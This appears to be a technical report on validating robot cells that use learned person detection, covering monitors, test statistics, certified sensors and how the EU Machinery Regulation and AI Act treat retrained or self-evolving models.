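In one arrangement, a monitor checks for signs that the network is unreliable and switches to a safe action if it finds any. For example, it might stop the arm when the image is too dark or unlike anything in the training data. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a monitor for cars and argues that it can provide the evidence of fault detection that ISO 26262 requires, even if the AI fails silently.

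The monitor has to catch nearly all of the network's misses, however. If the network misses one entry in 1,000 and the monitor catches 99% of those misses, the rate of uncaught misses is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or PL b. To reach PL d, the monitor would have to catch 99.87%. A brightness check won't catch the network's failure to detect a technician crouching in good light, and TR 5469 warns that a network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

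Another arrangement uses a conventional function to limit what the AI can do. In the example cell, the floor scanner could keep its full protective zone while the camera slows the arm as someone approaches. If the camera misses the person, the scanner still stops the arm in time. This arrangement is level C, and the camera is useful because it reduces the number of full stops.

A small change in the settings can move the same camera to level A1. With the arm slowed to 0.5 m/s, the cell needs 1.72 m of separation instead of 2.12 m. If the integrator shrinks the scanner's zone by 0.40 m because the camera "will already have slowed the arm", people's safety now depends on the camera. It also depends on the camera if the network is allowed to cancel a scanner's stop after classifying the approaching object as a driverless cart.

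The remaining option is to have several networks vote, but they can miss the same person. If two of three networks must agree before the arm stops, one correct detection isn't enough. Letting any single detection stop the arm is safer, but then a false alarm from any network stops it too.

#### Standards in preparation

TR 5469 gives advice and contains no requirements to comply with. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply them. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three subjects for the series as for TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Part 1 contains the requirements and is for use with the applicable functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*.

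The series is still in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. An integrator can't yet cite a finished specification as evidence that a camera network is acceptable.

ISO/TR 22100-5 describes how to consider machine learning in the risk assessment of a machine, but its scope excludes safety-related sensors and control systems that use AI. IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors for protecting people. TR 5469 cites its Part 1, along with IEC 61496 on protective sensing devices, as an example of how to break person detection into software functions that engineers can trace. One such function might require a certain number of pixels to return a value within a set tolerance. This works well for measuring distance, but it is harder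 to write a tolerance for "looks like a person". TR 5469 gives the example of someone in a wheelchair, whom a specification for detecting pedestrians might omit.

### Testing posture, clothing and lighting

Clothing can affect detection enough to require a separate model. In February, OMRON introduced a camera module for factories where people wear cleanroom suits, which distort the outline of the body. BitCity's *OMRON presenta una nuova telecamera per il rilevamento umano* (2026) reports that the company trained it to recognise people who are standing, sitting, crouching or lying down, because workers do all of these when refilling or repairing a machine. The module signals the machine's controller, which can then switch to a safer mode. The announcement calls the detection reliable but gives no miss rates for the four postures, so an integrator would have to ask for them.

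A single average detection rate wouldn't be enough. Suppose technicians crouch in 2% of entries and the network misses 5% of those, but only 0.01% of the others. It detects 99.89% of entries overall, yet 91% of its misses involve a crouching person, who is probably clearing a jam with their head near the arm. TR 5469 says more generally that metrics reduce information and can obscure safety problems.

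Four postures, four kinds of clothing, three light levels and three degrees of concealment make 144 combinations to test separately. By the same rule of three, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each combination requires 3,000 independent entries without a miss, or 432,000 in all. At one entry a minute, the tests would fill 900 eight-hour shifts, and the result would still fall far short of PL d.

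Rare conditions don't all need such a low miss rate, because their contribution to total misses depends on how often they occur. If a technician lies on the floor in one entry in 1,000, missing one in 1,000 of those adds only one miss per million entries. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often in the test data than they occur in the factory. This makes testing much more efficient for unusual postures, but not for people walking upright in good light. They account for most entries, so the network has to detect them almost without exception.

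The test also needs to measure the false alarm rate at the same setting as the miss rate, since an engineer can reduce misses by lowering the network's threshold for reporting a person, which tends to cause more false alarms. At 20 images a second, one false detection in 10,000 images stops the arm about seven times an hour. One in 100,000 stops it about once every 83 minutes.

The detector's test results apply only while conditions in the factory resemble those in the test. Winter jackets, new lamps or a repainted mill can change the images. The integrator can record the conditions the test covered and treat a departure from them as a change to the safety function that requires new testing, much as a new gripper requires new contact measurements.

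### What manufacturers have certified

A certificate can cover a sensor, a chip or a company's development process, and only some of these certificates are relevant to whether a network detects people. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (April 2025) announced that a camera sensor had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508. The sensor uses AI to detect a person in a critical zone and stops the machine within milliseconds. Invanta described it as the first camera sensor of its kind to receive this certification.

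SIL 1 is below the PL d that Part 2 of the robot standard assigns to a protective stop by default, so this sensor alone wouldn't be enough for the example cell. A buyer should also check whether any such certificate covers the trained network's ability to detect people under stated conditions, or mainly the electronics and the sensor's response to faults.

Products at higher levels mostly measure distance. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* describes an ultrasonic sensor with a dangerous failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a type-examination certificate from the testing company exida. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes SICK's safeVisionary2, which builds a three-dimensional image by timing reflected light. Rocking Robots reports that the Mantis arm, which has built-in proximity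 detection, also measures range.

| Product | How it detects people | Certified level |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta camera sensor | AI analysis of images | SIL 1 |
| SICK safeVisionary2 | Time of flight of light | PL c |
| Sonair ADAR One | Ultrasound | SIL 2 and PL d |
| Mantis MR-1 | Range sensing on the arm | PL d |

These sensors can stop a robot without recognising what is in front of them, so no one has to establish whether a network has learned what people look like. However, a pallet may trigger the same response as a person and interrupt production.

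The chip maker NVIDIA sells a computing platform for robots with a separate safety processor that it calls "SIL 3 capable". The platform's base software is certified to automotive safety standards. These components are useful because a neural network that detects people in camera images needs reliable hardware, but they don't show how often the network misses someone, since a computer with no faults will still reproduce the network's mistakes. Agility Robotics is building its own human detection system on the platform for its humanoid robot, Digit. The company says in *Built for the Real World* that every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers when it poses motion and stability risks, and that its next generation is meant to work without them.

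Other companies present learned detection as an addition to existing protection. ifm (2026) advertises a camera for construction machines that detects people up to 30 m away and warns the driver, calling it "an additional layer of protection". B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety* reports that SICK and NVIDIA are still evaluating how AI could support safety in changing factory environments. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that uses cameras to detect people working with robots.

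The car industry has gone a little further with certification. In August, TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800. It covers the management processes for developing AI at Dongfeng Motor's development centre, not how well a particular model detects pedestrians.

### Whether to allow learned detection now

One argument for allowing machine learning is that a camera that recognises people and their posture could need shorter distances and fewer stops than conventional sensors do. In the example cell, a floor scanner adds 1.12 m to the required distance and stops the arm for every trolley. If workers get so tired of these stops that they bypass the scanner for one entry in 100, the cell is less safe than with a network that misses one entry in 1,000.

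Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that anyone who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. He expects this to change, and people may one day have to explain why they didn't use AI if it would have prevented the accident. He adds that some people think that day will never come and others think it has already passed for simpler applications.

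It is difficult to produce evidence that a machine-learning system is safe. The testing company TÜV SÜD says only a few established procedures make AI test results usable in a conformity assessment. It has partnered with QuantPi, whose software puts statistical confidence limits on a model's behaviour without access to its internal parameters or training data. This could make tests more consistent and easier to audit, but a small sample still can't prove a low failure rate, and the limits hold only if the test cases resemble conditions in the factory. An assessor following TR 5469 would also want to examine the training data. Better statistics are needed, though both companies sell testing services and have a commercial interest in this method.

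The evidence needed depends heavily on the performance level. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect the 300,000 hours needed for PL b in less than a month, and a manufacturer could repeat this for each new model. The same fleet would need nine months for PL d and seven and a half years for PL e. Learned detection is therefore easier to defend where the injury would be slight or another safeguard provides most of the risk reduction. Kindermann reports that some people would regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 only lightly. He is wary of this because developers tend to put data into a system and cheer when it behaves well. He wants them to manage requirements and versions and show that the concept is valid.

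For the example cell, the integrator has little reason to rely on a network alone. The cell is fixed, the light curtain and scanner can already meet PL d, and the technician's posture is hardest to recognise during the most dangerous task. Using the camera to slow the arm early gives much of the production benefit without making anyone's safety depend on it. It also produces a record of when the scanner detected someone the camera missed, which a manufacturer would need as evidence before giving the camera a larger role. Learned detection is easier to justify for a mobile robot that has to recognise a person lying across its route, because a simple distance measurement may not distinguish the person from a low pallet. Even then, the robot can avoid having to distinguish them by stopping for both.

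## Approving a machine whose behaviour can change

Approval applies to a machine as it was tested, and the example cell may not stay that way for long. An engineer may retrain the picking model for new castings, a production manager may want the arm to move faster, and a supplier may send a better person detector. Each time, someone has to decide which parts of the original approval still hold and whether the result is legally a new machine.

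### The approval routine

Before the cell goes into service, the integrator works through five steps:

1. Assess the risks and set limits on the cell's tasks, parts, speeds and space.
2. Verify that the cell matches its design, for example that the speed limit at the bench really is 0.25 m/s.
3. Validate that the cell protects people in use, by measuring such things as stopping distances and contact forces with the real parts.
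4. Record the safety settings, software versions and checksums.
5. Complete the legal assessment, sign the declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

Verification alone can miss a design error. If the drawing shows a protective zone that is too short and the integrator sets the scanner to match, the cell passes verification. Validation should reveal the mistake, because the arm will still be moving when a test object reaches it.

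A checksum is a short number that the controller calculates from its safety settings. Changing a setting almost certainly changes the checksum, so a technician can check one number against the file instead of hundreds of values. With a 32-bit checksum, an accidental change has about one chance in 4.3 billion of going unnoticed. Someone tampering with the settings can often make a simple checksum match, so protection against tampering requires a cryptographic one.

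The checksum for the safety settings may not cover a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the integrator should record a separate checksum for the model file. This works for a model that stays fixed between updates, but the checksum of a model that learns during use changes with every adjustment.

| When the behaviour changes | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| During training before sale, after which the model stays fixed | Nothing, because the first approval covers the finished model |
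| In an update that the manufacturer planned | Verification, the affected tests and the record of versions |
| In an update that nobody planned | The risk assessment, then every step that depends on it |
| Through learning during use | Nothing for each adjustment, if the first assessment covered the full range and safety functions enforce its limits |

### What EU law requires from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) turns much of this routine into specific legal duties from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes in intended ways, if those hazards are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the assessment should also address software updates the manufacturer already foresees.

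If the picking model keeps learning from every grip, the integrator can't list in advance all the grips it will use, but can assess the worst one that the gripper, the payload and the arm's boundaries allow.

A model can also change in ways nobody intended, such as by learning to toss parts into the holder because this saves a second. IBF Solutions reports that the draft of the new EN ISO 12100 addresses such behaviour in its risk assessment section. An integrator would be unwise to wait for the new edition, since the Regulation already requires manufacturers to identify the hazards a machine may generate.

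The European Union also sets requirements for the control system and its software:

- Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. Keeping the last approved model ready to reinstall would help.
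- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to it.
- A log must show which versions of the safety software someone uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload.
- For self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for one year.

The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed the decision data must be. A person detector that checks 20 images a second makes about 631 million decisions in a year of continuous running. At 100 bytes each, the decisions fill 63 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Saving every image at 100 kilobytes would take 63 terabytes. After an accident, the recorded decisions could show that the network detected nobody, but an investigator would probably need the images to find out why.

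Manufacturers must obtain a third-party assessment where a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" ensures a safety function. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists safety components of this kind (item 5) and machines with such systems built in (item 6). A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work, carries out the assessment. It can examine a representative design, assess the manufacturer's full quality system or check one individual machine. The last option suits a cell that the integrator builds only once.

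For a built-in system, the requirement covers only that system, not the rest of the cell. If the integrator buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed, installing it doesn't by itself require a new third-party assessment. The picking model doesn't need one either, as long as conventional safety functions protect people from its mistakes.

### Substantial modification

The European Union defines a "substantial modification" as a change that meets all of these conditions:

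- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever substantially modifies a machine legally becomes its manufacturer. A factory that does this to its own cell must assess the risks, compile the technical file, follow the right assessment procedure and sign a new declaration. If the change affects only one machine in a linked group, these duties cover only that machine. Repairs and maintenance that don't affect compliance aren't substantial modifications.

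The last condition makes the definition narrower than its name suggests. A bad update could make the arm more dangerous without requiring any new guard, because reinstalling the old version would fix the problem. The recitals use a looser test, whether the change requires "new significant protective measures", but the definition is the binding text. A change outside the definition can still injure someone, and the employer's duties under workplace safety law still apply.

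A stricter rule treats importers and distributors as the manufacturer if they modify a product already on the market so that its compliance "might be affected". A distributor who loads a retrained detector onto cameras in its warehouse could meet this test even if the change requires no new guard.

What counts as a planned update is also debatable. A handbook sentence saying that the software may receive updates is too vague to count as a plan. A useful plan would state which parts of the model may change, which limits stay fixed and which tests every new version has to pass. The manufacturer could then assess the risks of the whole range of permitted changes before the sale, in line with the recitals.

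The integrator is the manufacturer of the finished cell, but may not have foreseen an automatic update that the arm's maker planned. It is safest to switch automatic updates off and install each update only after checking what it changes.

### Whether "self-evolving" includes fixed models

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025) points out that the omission matters for almost every AI system in machinery, because the vast majority adapt their parameters during training but not after deployment. A person detector with fixed weights is a typical example.

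On the narrow reading, "self-evolving" covers only systems that can keep changing after sale. This fits the term's ordinary meaning, since a fixed network always gives the same output for the same image. The rules on risk assessment also refer to evolution during the machine's lifecycle, and the rules on control systems mention a learning phase. The drafting history supports this reading too, because the list of products for third-party assessment originally included all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, and the legislators later replaced this with the "self-evolving" wording.

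Recital 55 gives some support to both sides. The European Union exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed network can no longer learn, which favours the narrow reading. But it learned to recognise people through training, not step-by-step programming, so it doesn't clearly fit the exemption.

Recital 54 better supports the broad reading. It explains that these systems need third-party assessment because of characteristics such as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A fixed network, like one that keeps learning, depends on its training data and is hard to inspect. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that the law covers systems based on their adaptability, not on when they learn, so a model with fixed parameters may still be covered. Intertek sells certification, so the broad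 reading would bring it more work.

The broad reading also makes the rule apply to more products. ISO/IEC TR 5469 advises letting a model keep learning in service only if it can't affect a safety function. If manufacturers follow that advice, items 5 and 6 would cover hardly any products under the narrow reading. The legislators might still have wanted that, because a safety function that rewrites itself is the most worrying case.

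The consequences for a fixed person detector depend on who sells it:

| | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless suitable harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements |
| Detector that an integrator builds into its own machine | Notified body, for the detector only | The integrator can probably assess it alone |

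The narrow reading makes little difference to the separate detector because devices that detect people are also in Part B of Annex I. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover everything relevant. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission saw no legal way to avoid third-party assessment if those standards are late. At the same meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. The dispute therefore matters most for detectors that integrators build into their own machines, to which Part B may not apply.

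Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against corruption and parts of the rules on control systems. The draft on AI-based safety functions still lacked full agreement in the editorial group. The finished guide won't be binding, and the Commission told its expert group that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

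The narrow reading is closer to the wording, but the broad one fits the stated reasons better. Until a court decides between them, a manufacturer who uses machine learning in a safety function should budget for an assessment by a notified body. An unnecessary assessment wastes time and money, but if the manufacturer skips a compulsory one, the authorities can challenge every machine already sold.

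### The AI Act and the single regime for machinery

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in any sector. High-risk systems include AI safety components in products that need third-party assessment under certain other EU laws. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether a built-in person detector counts as high-risk.

Annex I of the AI Act sorts product laws into two groups. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For products under the laws in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product law itself has to impose the high-risk requirements on manufacturers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

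The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it can adopt on its own unless Parliament or the Council objects. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those under the AI Act.

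#### The case for a single regime

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main benefit is that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. This duplication was a concern in April 2025, when Ireland asked whether a machine with AI would need two different notified bodies and the European Commission had no definitive answer.

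A single regime can also cover the whole safety function. In the example cell, whoever assesses the detector's miss rate also needs to consider how far the arm travels before it stops. If these were assessed in separate files, each file could look complete but be based on a different delay between the detector and the arm.

#### The trade unions' objection

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues in Social Europe that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain until August 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC says the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and that technical standards can't create protections missing from the law.

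The dates weaken part of this objection. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products had not started to apply, and the same amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 even for products that stayed in Section A. Moving machinery to Section B therefore adds no further delay if the Commission meets its deadline. If the Commission is late, however, the AI Act's own requirements won't fill the gap for machinery, although they would have under Section A.

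The Machinery Regulation will require a record of safety decisions for self-evolving systems, but on the narrow reading the forklift's fixed braking model wouldn't need one. Where a record exists, its only legal purpose is to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The law doesn't give the driver or a safety representative a right to see it.

The ETUC also worries that lawmakers could narrow the definition of a "safety component" enough to exclude systems like this brake. The European Union now explains that AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance doesn't fulfil a safety function. Even if a supplier sold the brake as "driver assistance", it should still count as a safety component, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, whatever their intended purpose.

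A single regime seems sensible for machinery, but its value depends on a delegated act that nobody has seen yet. A manufacturer now designing a machine to sell in late 2028 has to guess what the act will require. The AI Act's requirements are the best available guide, since the Commission has to ensure a consistent level of protection.

### The American approach

The United States has no general rule requiring a third party to approve a retrained detector before a factory switches it on. The employer's duty to deal with recognised hazards applies before and after every update, regardless of whether the arm's maker planned the change or whether the cell needs a new guard.

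This approach avoids arguments over what "self-evolving" and "substantial" mean, and it covers risky changes that fall outside the EU's definition, but an inspector may not look at the detector until it has missed someone. European employers also have continuing duties, so the main difference is the EU's additional check before the machine or component goes on the market.

### Three changes to the example cell

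#### A retrained picking model

The factory starts making a new casting, and an engineer retrains the picking model to recognise it. The learned controller still works behind the fence, and a conventional program still moves each part from the shaped holder to the bench.

The engineer first compares the checksums of the safety settings from before and after the update. If they match, the speed and space limits should be unchanged, but those limits may not suit the new casting. The original assessment allowed for parts 0.4 m long. If the new casting is 0.6 m long and the gripper holds it at one end, it sticks out up to 0.2 m further, so the arm's boundary or the fence has to move. The holder also has to fit the new casting, and a heavier casting would require new stopping and contact tests.

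If the casting is within the original limits, the update is not a substantial modification, because it creates no new hazard and increases no risk. The engineer can then test the new model, record its version and checksum, and return the cell to production. By the rule of three, 300 independent picks in a row without a drop would show with 95% confidence that the model drops fewer than one part in 100.

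#### A higher speed limit

The production manager wants the arm to move at 0.5 m/s near the bench instead of 0.25 m/s. A technician could do this in a minute without retraining anything, but it affects safety more than the new picking model does. At the higher speed, the stopping distance grows from 34 to 88 mm, and the calculated peak force on a trapped hand doubles from 265 to 530 newtons, above the limit of 280. The required performance level may also rise from PL d to PL e.

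The cell would then need something like a light curtain that stops the arm before a hand reaches it. If the integrator hadn't planned for the higher speed, adding the curtain and connecting it to the safety controller would make the change a substantial modification. If the factory made the change itself, it would become the manufacturer.

A smaller increase elsewhere could have a different legal result. Suppose the cell uses a floor scanner, and the factory raises the arm's top speed from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s, which increases the required separation from 2.12 to 2.30 m. If there is enough floor space, the technician only has to enlarge the scanner's zone by 0.18 m. This adds no protective device, so on a literal reading it isn't a substantial modification. The change still requires a new risk assessment, new stopping tests and a new checksum, because a technician who forgot to enlarge the zone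 would leave people unprotected.

#### An updated person detector

Suppose a certified camera-based detector triggers the protective stop, and its supplier releases a new version that recognises crouching people better. If a notified body approved the detector by type-examination, the supplier must report any change that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. The certificate lasts at most five years. A supplier that updates the detector every six months could need nine additional approvals in that time, as well as new evidence for each version.

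The integrator also has to check the new version in the cell. If it recognises people more reliably but takes 0.05 seconds longer, the person and the arm can together close another 0.05 s × 2.6 m/s = 0.13 m at full speed, so the detection zone has to grow.

If the camera only slows the arm early and a scanner with its full protective zone still controls the stop, the update is much simpler to approve. The factory only has to check that the scanner's settings haven't changed and that the camera can't override the scanner.

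The hardest case is a factory that retrains the certified network itself, perhaps so that it recognises staff in new grey overalls. The supplier didn't plan this version, and the existing certificate doesn't cover it. The change may count as a substantial modification, depending partly on whether it increases the risk, and the factory can't know that without testing the network again. Until it has the results, the factory should leave the floor scanner in control of the stop.
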